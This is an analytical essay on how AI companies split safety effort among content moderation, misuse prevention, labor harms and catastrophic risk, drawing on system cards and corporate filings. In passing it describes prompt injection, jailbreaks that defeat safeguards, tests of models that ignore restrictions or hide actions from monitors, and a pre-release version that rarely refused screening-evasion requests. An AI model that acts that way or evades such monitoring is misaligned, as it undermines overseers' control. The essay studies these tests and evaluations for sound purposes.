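# How AI companies divide their safety effort, and whether content moderation crowds out other work

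## The kinds of harm work and what crowding out means

Companies that offer AI systems to the public pay people to find, prevent and repair the harm those systems cause. This paid effort, called harm work, includes keeping a chatbot from writing hateful text, tracking down fraudsters, checking conditions at a contractor that labels data, and testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Harm work uses staff, money and computing power, and it can delay a product's release while tests run. A company's safety budget is the total amount of these resources and delay that it will accept.

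A company that says it invests heavily in safety may spend a lot on one harm and almost nothing on another, so a board member, regulator or journalist has to ask which harms the money goes toward. A harder question is whether the large budget caused the small one. Some people suspect that content moderation, the part of harm work that users notice most, uses up effort that would otherwise go to graver or less visible harms. Others suspect that worry about catastrophe draws effort away from everyday harms.

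### Four kinds of harm work

Content moderation means deciding which outputs and uploads are unacceptable in themselves (hate, sexual or violent material, self-harm) and blocking them. It includes writing the content policy. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes human moderators training ChatGPT not to produce hateful language. The image generator Midjourney used a cruder method. For a time it banned a list of terms about the human reproductive system, so a user who typed "cervix" got no picture.

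Misuse prevention means stopping people from using a system to harm others, for example by fraud, hacking or influence campaigns. A typical task is to find and suspend an account whose owner is using the model to write malware. Gahntz counts that as moderation too, and the two are hard to separate. Moderation deals with content that is objectionable in itself, such as a slur, while misuse prevention deals with content that does harm only through what the user does next, such as a polite email asking a pensioner to confirm her bank details.

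Labor harms affect workers whose jobs AI changes or removes, and those who label data and review disturbing material. Work on these harms might include auditing pay and psychological support at a moderation contractor. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) reports research done jointly with a union of moderators based in Africa, and concludes that the moderators lack the conditions for "decent work". Work on labor harms is hard to separate from content moderation when moderation is itself the harmful job, because a company that expands moderation can also increase the need to protect its moderators.

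Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass harm, for example through AI-assisted weapons, very large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. Before a release, staff may test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

Companies do not necessarily sort their own rules this way. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists Anthropic's usage rules, which ban sexually explicit content, fraudulent practices and weapons development under a single policy. A team that enforces such a policy does three kinds of harm work, and its headcount alone does not show how much effort goes to each. Labor harms do not fit naturally in a usage policy, because it binds the company's customers rather than the company as an employer.

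### Who counts as a deployer

From here on, "deployer" means any company that offers an AI system to users. It may have built the model, as OpenAI and Google did, or bought access to one, as a bank or retailer might.

The European Union's AI Act draws a different line, between providers and deployers. According to *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) classify a company that offers a chatbot under its own trademark as a provider, and a media outlet whose editors use AI to help write their coverage as a deployer. They classify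 a company that builds an image generator and publishes deepfakes made with it as both.

OpenAI is a provider under the EU AI Act because it offers ChatGPT, and a bank that puts its own name on a chatbot may well be one too. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, while deployers must disclose deepfakes. Readers who search the Act only for the duties of "deployers" will therefore miss duties that fall on the largest AI companies.

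### Crowding out, imbalance and neglect

Crowding out occurs when more effort on one harm causes a company to put less effort into another than it otherwise would have. Imbalance means that one harm gets more effort than another, and neglect means that a harm gets little. An observer can establish imbalance or neglect from a single snapshot of how a company divides its effort, but not crowding out, because that depends on what the company would have done otherwise.

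Writers easily slip from saying that a topic is neglected to saying that other topics crowded it out. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in the technical documents of seven leading model series from 2022 to 2025, and in the papers of top AI conferences. Discrimination, hate speech and harmful content were on the developers' agenda from early on. Deskilling (the loss of human abilities through reliance on AI) and addiction hardly figured, and only ten of some 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with cognitive and mental health. They write that the industry attended to the favored topics "at the expense of" the others. Their counts are good evidence of imbalance and neglect, but don't show how much work there would have been on addiction if companies had cared less about hate speech. The comparison is also not between harmful content and catastrophic risks,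 because the favored topics include cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

A small model makes the difference exact. Suppose a company divides its staff between content moderation (e₁ people) and some other harm (e₂ people), and values the result at

w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the company cares about each harm, for whatever reason. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the tenth moderator adds less than the first.

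If the company has a fixed staff of 100, its best split is the one where moving a person from one harm to the other would gain nothing. This happens when w₁/√e₁ = w₂/√e₂, or e₁/e₂ = (w₁/w₂)². With equal weights, the split is 50/50. If the company then doubles the weight on content, perhaps after a scandal over offensive images, the ratio becomes four to one and the split becomes 80/20. Thirty people move to content from the other harm, even though the company cares about that harm as much as before.

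Now suppose the company is not limited to 100 people and can hire as many as it likes at a constant cost c each. It assigns people to each harm until the last one is just worth the cost, which gives e₁ = (w₁/2c)² and e₂ = (w₂/2c)². The content weight w₁ does not appear in the second formula, so changing it does not affect the second team. If c is such that the company starts with 50 people on each harm, doubling the content weight raises the moderation team to 200 and leaves the other team at 50.

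An intermediate case is probably more realistic. In this case, the cost of each additional hire rises in proportion to total staff, because specialists are scarce or managers are overloaded. The company then grows to about 136 people, and the other team shrinks to 27.

| After the content weight doubles | Content | Other harm | Total | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed staff of 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
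| Hiring cost rises with staff | 109 | 27 | 136 | 23 |
| Hiring at constant cost | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0 |

Crowding out can therefore happen only if the budget is fixed or costly to expand, and whether real safety budgets are like that is an empirical question. Content takes 80 percent of the staff in every row of the table, so the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the company that displaced 30 people from the one that displaced nobody.

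Headcounts over time are better evidence, but they can also mislead. If the total staff triples to 300 in the same year as the content weight doubles, the other team gets a fifth of the staff, or 60 people, which is ten more than before. With equal weights it would have had 150. The company could truthfully announce that the team grew, even though crowding out left it 90 people smaller than it would have been.

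Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The figure of 30 depends on using square roots. With logarithms, the same doubling gives a split of about 67/33, which displaces 17 staff. The model also treats the two kinds of work as separate, but a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) built to catch hate speech may help the weapons team too. When work carries over like this, the number of displaced staff overstates how much protection is lost.

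### What "AI safety" covers

Some of the confusion about safety budgets comes from the word itself, on which people in the field do not agree.

Many early AI safety researchers took safety to mean preventing catastrophe. *Alignment and safety part one*, a post on the history of the term, cites its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, the danger that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Catastrophic Conception and find it in mission statements, research papers and a series of introductory posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. An influential 2021 agenda from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, for instance, emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks".

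Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a wider definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, loss of privacy and economic harm then count as safety problems, just as bioterrorism does. The definition can still exclude work on whether a powerful system is legitimate, or on justice for people it has already harmed, because such work need not aim to reduce harm.

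They argue that defining safety in terms of future catastrophe would split up related technical research. Most of that research uses existing models, and its methods work much the same way whatever the harm. A language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions, for example, both come from the text it learned from. Their second argument is that if safety means preventing catastrophe, work on present harms automatically loses priority, however much good it does, and developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They conclude that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

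One worry is that work on catastrophic risk would then lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. This is hard to fault as a rule for ranking research, but it is less reassuring as a forecast of what a company will do, because someone at the company has to make the comparison and commercial pressure can affect the result. In the model, the definition determines which harms appear in the formula but not how much weight each one gets.

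Others fear that content filters will discredit AI safety work as a whole. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) is by a researcher on alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Christiano put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20 percent. The post warns that if companies present extremely inoffensive chatbots as successes of alignment, frustrated users may come to equate the whole problem with "making AI systems inoffensive", and the backlash could hurt efforts to prevent catastrophe. In reply, one reader cited Stability AI, which had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual material. The reader said the resulting anger pushed users toward training their own models.

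In the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an attendee at a panel of the committee that advises the White House on AI described the same worry, that the wider definition groups content moderation, which is inherently political, with the nonpolitical work of defending against bioweapons. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper accepts Christiano's point about backlash but denies that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

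In February 2025, the UK government acted on a version of this worry when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus "on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would still work on fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, as well as chemical and biological weapons. The government kept plainly criminal harms and dropped those that voters argue about, so it did not divide catastrophic harms from all others.

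These complaints are all about reputation, so a person could share them and still believe that filters take no staff from any other team. The claim that content moderation crowds out other work comes from the same irritation, but it is also a claim about budgets, and that needs separate evidence.

### The mirror claim

The opposite charge has a longer published history. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to older fears that misplaced alarm about AI would divert resources, citing a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

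The charge is most persuasive when it is about who gains from talk of extinction. Such talk makes a company's product sound powerful, steers lawmakers toward systems that do not exist yet, and fills the discussion with executives and technologists while people whom AI harms now go unheard. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarizes the argument as saying that this helps technology companies avoid pressing legal and ethical questions, such as those about copyright and surveillance. A person can hold this view without dismissing catastrophe. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, a paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and object only that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

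In the same model of a company's budget, other safety work can also crowd out content moderation. If the weight on other work doubles while the staff stays fixed at 100, content moderation falls from 50 people to 20. Anyone who accepts the mechanism in one direction must also accept it in the other, so the remaining disagreement is over which weight rose and by how much.

Most of the existing tests, however, concern public debate. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms into premises and find the causal links weak. They argue that ChatGPT's success explains the rush of investment more simply than talk of doom does, and note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They add that attention is not always zero-sum, but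 they allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data could be a priority for reducing present harms but useless against existential ones. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral source, but its examples are easy to check.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe and did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat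 lower, a possible sign of distraction, but this effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

That is fairly strong evidence against distraction in individual readers. But it does not apply to a manager with a fixed number of jobs to fill, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the effects on funding, expertise and institutional agendas as still open.

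## Reading system cards for the harms they test

Public documents show some of a manager's choices about which harms to work on. The most detailed is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Recent cards can run to hundreds of pages, and readers can work out which harms the developer tested for and whether the results changed the product. A card is evidence only about the developer, because other companies that deploy the model, such as a bank that buys access to it, did not run those tests.

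### What a keyword search can find

The quickest way to read many cards is to search them for keywords, as Chalkidis and Søgaard did with documents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. Their year-by-year grid shows the gap on deskilling and addiction. It also shows that cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm got more attention in the last two years of the survey.

Weapons therefore became a higher priority while hate speech stayed on the agenda. This is only weak evidence against the view that one topic crowds out the other, because a company can always add a chapter to a document but often can't add another person to a team.

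They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine learning and language conferences. Papers on AI safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, or from 9 to 12 percent of everything published there. Ten of the 2025 papers, about half a percent of that year's safety papers, were on cognitive and mental health. Two of those dealt with addiction and none with deskilling. Harmful content was the fourth most common topic, behind false information, discrimination and malicious users.

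The survey has two limits that matter for judging a safety budget. Chalkidis and Søgaard left out socioeconomic and environmental risks, and say they did not mean to play them down, so their grid is not evidence that developers ignore jobs or data workers. They also count a topic as "considered" if a developer discusses it, tests for it or states an intention to reduce it, so a sentence of concern about misinformation scores the same as a month of trials.

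The survey also stops in 2025, and part of the gap has since begun to close. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how the model treats users under 18, with emotional reliance as one of six categories. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed two mental health benchmarks in its contents. Neither list has a heading for deskilling.

### A procedure for coding a card

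A reader has to go through a card by hand to get a closer measure of effort than mentions provide. The following steps require only the card and a spreadsheet.

1. List every evaluation, meaning every heading under which the developer reports a result. Leave out introductions, discussions and conclusions.
2. Assign each one to content moderation, misuse prevention, labor harms or catastrophic risk. Keep a "mixed" row for tests that combine several kinds, and an "other" row for harms that fit none of the four, such as bias.
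3. Count the evaluations and the pages in each row. An entry runs from its first page to the first page of the next entry, and entries that start on the same page share it.
4. List the safeguards that changed what people got: a smaller group of users, blocked requests, a delay, or work that the company paused.
5. Note for each result whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on, with them off, or both ways.

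Ideally two people do this separately and compare their sheets. They will disagree, mostly about the same handful of cases.

### Hard cases

Sorting work by the harm it is meant to prevent, regardless of which technique it uses or which team does it, settles most of the disagreements.

The clearest example is a filter for bioweapon questions, which belongs under catastrophic risk even though it works like a content filter, with a classifier that reads the text and stops some of it. A page of virology is not objectionable in itself, as a slur is, and the same answer may be useful in a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Access to this material therefore depends on who the user is, whereas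 no company would verify users to give them access to hate speech.

Child sexual abuse material can count as content because it is unacceptable in itself, and as misuse because whoever makes it may also be harming a real child. Chalkidis and Søgaard file it under malicious uses, but it is better to classify each test by what the testers asked the model to do. A test of whether the model will produce the material goes under content, and a test of whether it will help an adult gain a child's trust goes under misuse. If a developer reports both together, the entry can go under content, marked so that another reader can move it and see what changes.

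Tests involving conversations about suicide are harder to classify. They don't test for misuse, since the person at risk is the user. The definition of content moderation includes self-harm, but the newer tests have little to do with forbidden text. OpenAI uses conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to notice it from the context and respond in a way that calms the situation. This is closer to a crisis line's work than a moderator's. For consistency, these tests stay under content moderation, again with a mark so that readers who care about mental health can separate them out. A company that improves these tests isn't necessarily spending more on policing offensive language.

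Help with hacking counts as misuse if the target is one person's email account and as catastrophic if the target is a power grid. Developers often test for both with the same exercises, so cyber tests should have their own row, which the reader can add first to one category and then to the other. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, counts as misuse because the attacker is using the system to harm someone else, even if the victim is the one who opened the program.

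Alignment tests go under catastrophic risk because a model that ignores its restrictions or hides its actions from a monitor is a small-scale loss of control. The same behavior can also cause customers to lose files. OpenAI measured unauthorized transactions and data loss in simulated workplaces, and it would have had good commercial reasons to do so even if nobody had worried about catastrophe. The row for loss of control therefore overstates how much work is done because of fear of catastrophe.

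Some safeguards also protect the company. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic says it made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic says it did this because recent models can speed up their own development and it does not want to help the actors most willing to break its terms of service. Those terms also forbid using Claude to build competing models. The entry can go under catastrophic risk, based on the safeguard's stated purpose, with a note that the company benefits commercially.

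Developers now test how well their models do paid office work, and they present these tests as selling points. The tests count as work on labor harms only if the developer also examines what the scores mean for the people who do that work now, though a reader worried about jobs might assume they all count.

### Results with safeguards on and off

The fifth step comes from *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). A pre-mitigation model refuses nothing, so testing it shows what an attacker could do with the model after getting past every safeguard. Tests of a post-mitigation model, which has been through safety training or sits behind filters, show what an attacker can get from the product as sold. Developers rarely published both sets of results.

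Suppose a company reports that its chatbot refuses 99 percent of questions about making a pathogen. If the model without safeguards gives useless answers to those questions, the refusals prevent very little harm for now, though the company still learns from good results that its safeguards may hold for a later, more capable model. If the model without safeguards gives expert answers, only the refusals protect the public, and anyone who steals the model or finds a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) can get those answers. In that case, Bowen and colleagues would allow the company to offer the model through its own servers, with restrictions, but not to release it for anyone to download.

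A model that answers dangerous questions may still be safe to release if its answers are too poor to help anyone do harm. Weak refusals are then a concern for the next model, whose answers may be better. Only a model that can give useful answers and doesn't reliably refuse needs stronger safeguards before any release. Readers need both the capability results and the refusal results to tell which situation the company is in.

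Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies published and found that OpenAI's card for its o1 model came closest to their standard, with detailed figures for the model with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't define the term or give results for the finished product. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta gave one sentence on weapons for Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model.

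Bowen and colleagues wrote about large-scale harms, and their argument is weaker for harmful content such as hate speech. Almost any capable language model can write a slur, so testing one without safeguards reveals little, and the important measure is how often the product writes one. With weapons, it is uncertain whether the model can help at all. A developer therefore needs more testing to learn as much about weapons as about hate speech, which partly explains the imbalance in a system card.

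*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers several versions of OpenAI's model, including one with its biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio got access on October 26 and found that an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading screening, although earlier models in the same condition had refused. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so an outside tester with only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test, and the model went on sale on November 17. Few published tests can be linked so closely to a change in a model before its release.

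### Two cards, coded

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, two days before OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies released successors in November, but the September cards are good for practice because they were published so close together and differ a good deal in layout.

The page counts in the table come from the two system cards' lists of contents, following the rules above. They exclude Anthropic's 40 pages on general capabilities. For OpenAI, they cover pages 7 to 70. Two rows have dashes because the count excludes the next chapter, which starts on page 71 and covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its rules for the most dangerous capabilities).

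| Kind of harm | Anthropic: results | Anthropic: pages | OpenAI: results | OpenAI: pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mixed (harmful requests, jailbreaks) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 8 | 15 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 14 | – | – |
| Catastrophic: weapons, AI that speeds up AI research | 8 | 31 | – | – |
| Catastrophic: loss of control | 19 | 44 | 18 | 51 |
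| Labor harms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other (bias, accuracy, health, model welfare) | 15 | 37 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 65 | 152 | 28 | 64 |

Content moderation takes up about 4 percent of the pages in each count, and OpenAI's share would be lower if the count included the Preparedness chapter. These pages cover child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders in Anthropic's card, and the under-18 tests and a mental health benchmark in OpenAI's. Tests of merely offensive content are counted in the mixed row because developers run them together with requests for help with crimes.

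Content gets fewer pages than other safety work even if all the mixed tests are counted as content. For Anthropic, adding the mixed tests and the five pages on political bias and social stereotypes brings content to 16 pages. Weapons and AI research together take up 31, not counting cyberattacks or loss of control. For OpenAI, adding the mixed tests brings content to 8 pages, while the chapter on whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning fills 28.

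The counts of results are less reliable. Eight of Anthropic's 19 results on loss of control come from one automated audit that reports results under eight headings. Counting the audit once lowers the total to 12.

So the published testing focuses heavily on catastrophic risks, which one would not expect if content work were taking over these companies' safety effort. But a card mostly describes work before release, and much of content moderation happens afterwards, when people read flagged conversations and close accounts. A company could therefore employ many moderators without its card showing it. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring its content categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards.

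The zeros for labor need the same care, because Anthropic does include a paragraph on crowd workers, whom it engages through outside platforms to compare answers and test the model adversarially. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its procurement contracts set out its standards. The paragraph gives no pay rate, number of workers or audit result. The chapter on capabilities has five pages on real-world professional tasks, including legal and office work, but no heading on what these capabilities might mean for lawyers or clerks.

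### Safeguards that made a difference

A safeguard that turns away customers or stops work is better evidence of a company's priorities than a test, which takes only some staff time. These are the main safeguards of that kind that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in the same two cards.

| Safeguard | Kind of harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biology filters | Catastrophic | Only vetted users get the model with looser filters |
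| Anthropic: cyber filters | Cyberattacks | The filters also block some harmless requests |
| Anthropic: safety instructions on claude.ai | Mixed | The model handles harmful requests better |
| OpenAI: security for internal use | Cyberattacks | Work that did not comply had to pause |
| OpenAI: alignment tests before internal use | Catastrophic | Staff got restricted access at first |
| OpenAI: monitoring of the model's tool use | Catastrophic | OpenAI accepts a "significant compute cost" |
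| OpenAI: limits for users under 18 | Content | Teenagers get stricter rules and prompts to take breaks |

Only the under-18 limits are purely about content. They changed the product, but OpenAI does not say they delayed anything. The pauses came from OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning that with the right tools, and without a person guiding each step, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

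Bad results did not always stop a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and even though Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". Because the company treated the graver risk in much the same way, its decision to release the model despite the worse content results does not by itself show that it fails to take content seriously.

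System cards are easier to interpret when readers know in advance which results could have stopped a release. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) help with this by separating the evaluations "used to assess" whether a model has reached a danger level from "additional informational assessments". Even the tests that bear on a decision may leave a lot of room for judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that the model does not cross its second biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside knows what number would have crossed it. If that is right, the biology tests are evidence that Anthropic spent effort, but weaker evidence that the effort constrained the company.

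### How page counts mislead

Page count is a poor measure of safety effort. The June card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, according to Willison, and the card for Fable 5.1, less than three months later, has about 210. That is about a third shorter, but the newer model is more capable and has the same biological safeguards. The card may be shorter because Anthropic edited it better or moved material to another document. Anthropic publishes separate risk reports, and the September card refers readers to the August report for part of its argument.

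A system card can also get shorter because models have improved. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models score near the top on them. Someone comparing successive cards might suspect neglect, when the company had mostly solved the problems those tests measured. Content tests are especially likely to become too easy, since developers have worked on them longest. OpenAI's standard content tests had already reached that point, and the company had replaced them with harder ones built from real conversations that its models handled badly.

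The work behind each page also varies enormously in cost. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict them. Anthropic's biology tests for Fable 5.2 included teams of experts, and trials in which people worked on a task for up to 16 hours. A company can run thousands of prompts about hate speech through an automatic grader for far less. Page counts may well understate spending on catastrophic risk. They badly understate spending on monitoring software that checks every tool the model uses, since a few sentences can describe a system that runs all day.

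System cards also contain padding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that many things have to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. Regulation adds more material. Anthropic brings in outside testers as part of its compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Some of the pages on catastrophic risk would probably be there even if nobody at the company worried about catastrophe.

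A chapter's position is no better guide to a company's priorities than its length. OpenAI put its Preparedness chapter on page 71 in September and near the front in November. The biology tests alone fill 16 pages of the November card (7 to 22), as many as Anthropic gave to chemical and biological tests in its September card. A reader judging by position would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI began to take bioweapons seriously only that autumn.

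Readers can reduce some of these distortions by comparing one developer's cards over time and noting which tests are new, continued or gone, and why. They can also consider whether outsiders could check the results, since Anthropic ran most of its September evaluations in-house. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examines how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but does not test the models themselves. A coder could add a column for how transparent and verifiable each test is. A content test that anyone with a paid account can repeat is stronger evidence than ten pages on an internal trial that outsiders cannot rerun.

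## Reading company reports and stock-market filings

A bank that offers its customers a chatbot doesn't publish a system card, but it has to publish an annual report if its shares trade on a stock exchange. Many large companies also publish sustainability reports, AI principles and governance policies. Outsiders can use these documents to compare hundreds of companies that deploy AI, including companies that have never trained a model.

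The documents show which risks a company will name in public, but rarely what it spends on them. A lawyer can write a sentence about biased lending decisions in an hour, whether the company has forty people working on the problem or none. Such a sentence is an acknowledgement, which is a company's public statement that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the company acts on it.

### What the largest companies name

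The broadest count of companies' acknowledgements of AI risks comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the research group MIT FutureTech. The group studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms. A language model compared each matching passage with a list of 24 AI risks, and a person then reviewed every decision about whether a company had acknowledged a risk.

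Of the largest 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70. The average company in the top 100 named about three of the 24 risks. These are the results for half of the list:

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
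| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | 3.9% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 1.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% |

"Toxic content" covers hate speech, violence, extremism, child sexual abuse material and pornography, so it is close to content moderation in the usual sense. It ranks twelfth, with nine of the top 100 companies' 292 acknowledgements, or 3 percent. Generously counting false information and disinformation campaigns as content moderation too raises the share to 13 percent.

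These figures are evidence against a simple form of the crowding-out claim, in which companies equate AI safety with keeping chatbots polite and so overlook everything else. Such a company would put toxic content near the top of its list. A defender of the claim could reply that discrimination, which does top the list, is really a form of content moderation. That reply is somewhat plausible for an image generator that draws every doctor as a man, but much less so for a bank, where the obvious worry is a credit model that turns down the wrong people.

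The 35 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe because the category is very wide. It ranges from cheaper malware to biological weapons, so a retailer that expects more hacking attempts counts the same as a laboratory that fears a pandemic. Only four companies named "dangerous capabilities" (abilities such as deception or self-copying that could enable mass harm), which is a better indicator of such concern.

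The 3 percent figure for jobs is probably a little low. The definition of "devaluation of human creativity" includes disruption of creative and knowledge-based industries, so some of the 25 companies that named it may have been thinking of workers.

Thirteen of the top 100 develop general-purpose models, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the thirteen (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment. But these developers were more likely than other companies to name both toxic content and dangerous capabilities, probably because a company with more AI has more AI risks to write about. The developers named eight risks on average.

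Saeri and colleagues also compared the acknowledgements with a separate survey in which experts rated how severe each harm could be by 2030. They used a rank correlation, which would be 1 if companies named risks in exactly the experts' order of severity and −1 if they named them in reverse. The correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The interval is wide because there are only 23 risks to compare, and it is consistent with either a weak positive relationship or a moderate negative one. So there is no good evidence that companies either avoid or favor naming the most severe risks.

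A company's own exposure to a risk did predict whether the company acknowledged it. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability on a five-point scale, and with each extra point, a top-100 company in that sector was 7.4 percentage points more likely to name the risk. Even so, companies in sectors the experts called "extremely vulnerable" to a risk left it unmentioned 77 percent of the time.

Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported at least one mitigation, meaning an action to reduce AI risk. Only 68 named any risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without naming a risk it addressed. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each mitigation to a risk, but gave up because companies seldom supplied enough detail. A statement such as "We have an AI ethics committee" could apply to any of the 24 risks. This lack of detail is disappointing for anyone trying to work out how a company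 divides its effort.

### Why silence is weak evidence

The survey covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, three of the developers whose division of effort matters most. Its figure of 15 percent for misalignment does not describe them.

Saeri and colleagues also left out system cards and other documents about single models, because they wanted statements about the whole company. This choice is reasonable, but it means a developer could publish a long chapter on tests for loss of control in a system card and still be counted as not addressing the subject if its annual report never mentioned it. The low figures for misalignment and dangerous capabilities therefore measure how much these concerns appear in the documents that boards and investors read, not how much testing the engineers do.

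Companies may also keep quiet because describing a security weakness helps attackers, or because they give some information to regulators in confidence. California, for instance, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, and the public does not see those reports. Before publishing, the researchers emailed 173 companies to ask if anything was missing. Sixteen answered, so the record for most companies includes only what a search in early 2026 could find.

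Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the researchers say that no funder influenced the results. The data and code are public, so readers can trace a figure to the company and passage behind it. They can also test whether companies that name toxic content name fewer of the more serious risks than others of similar size and sector.

### Risks to the investor

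The purpose of an annual report helps explain the pattern in the MIT data. In the United States, listed companies file their annual reports on Form 10-K, which has to describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Harm to other people belongs there only if it could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers for the company.

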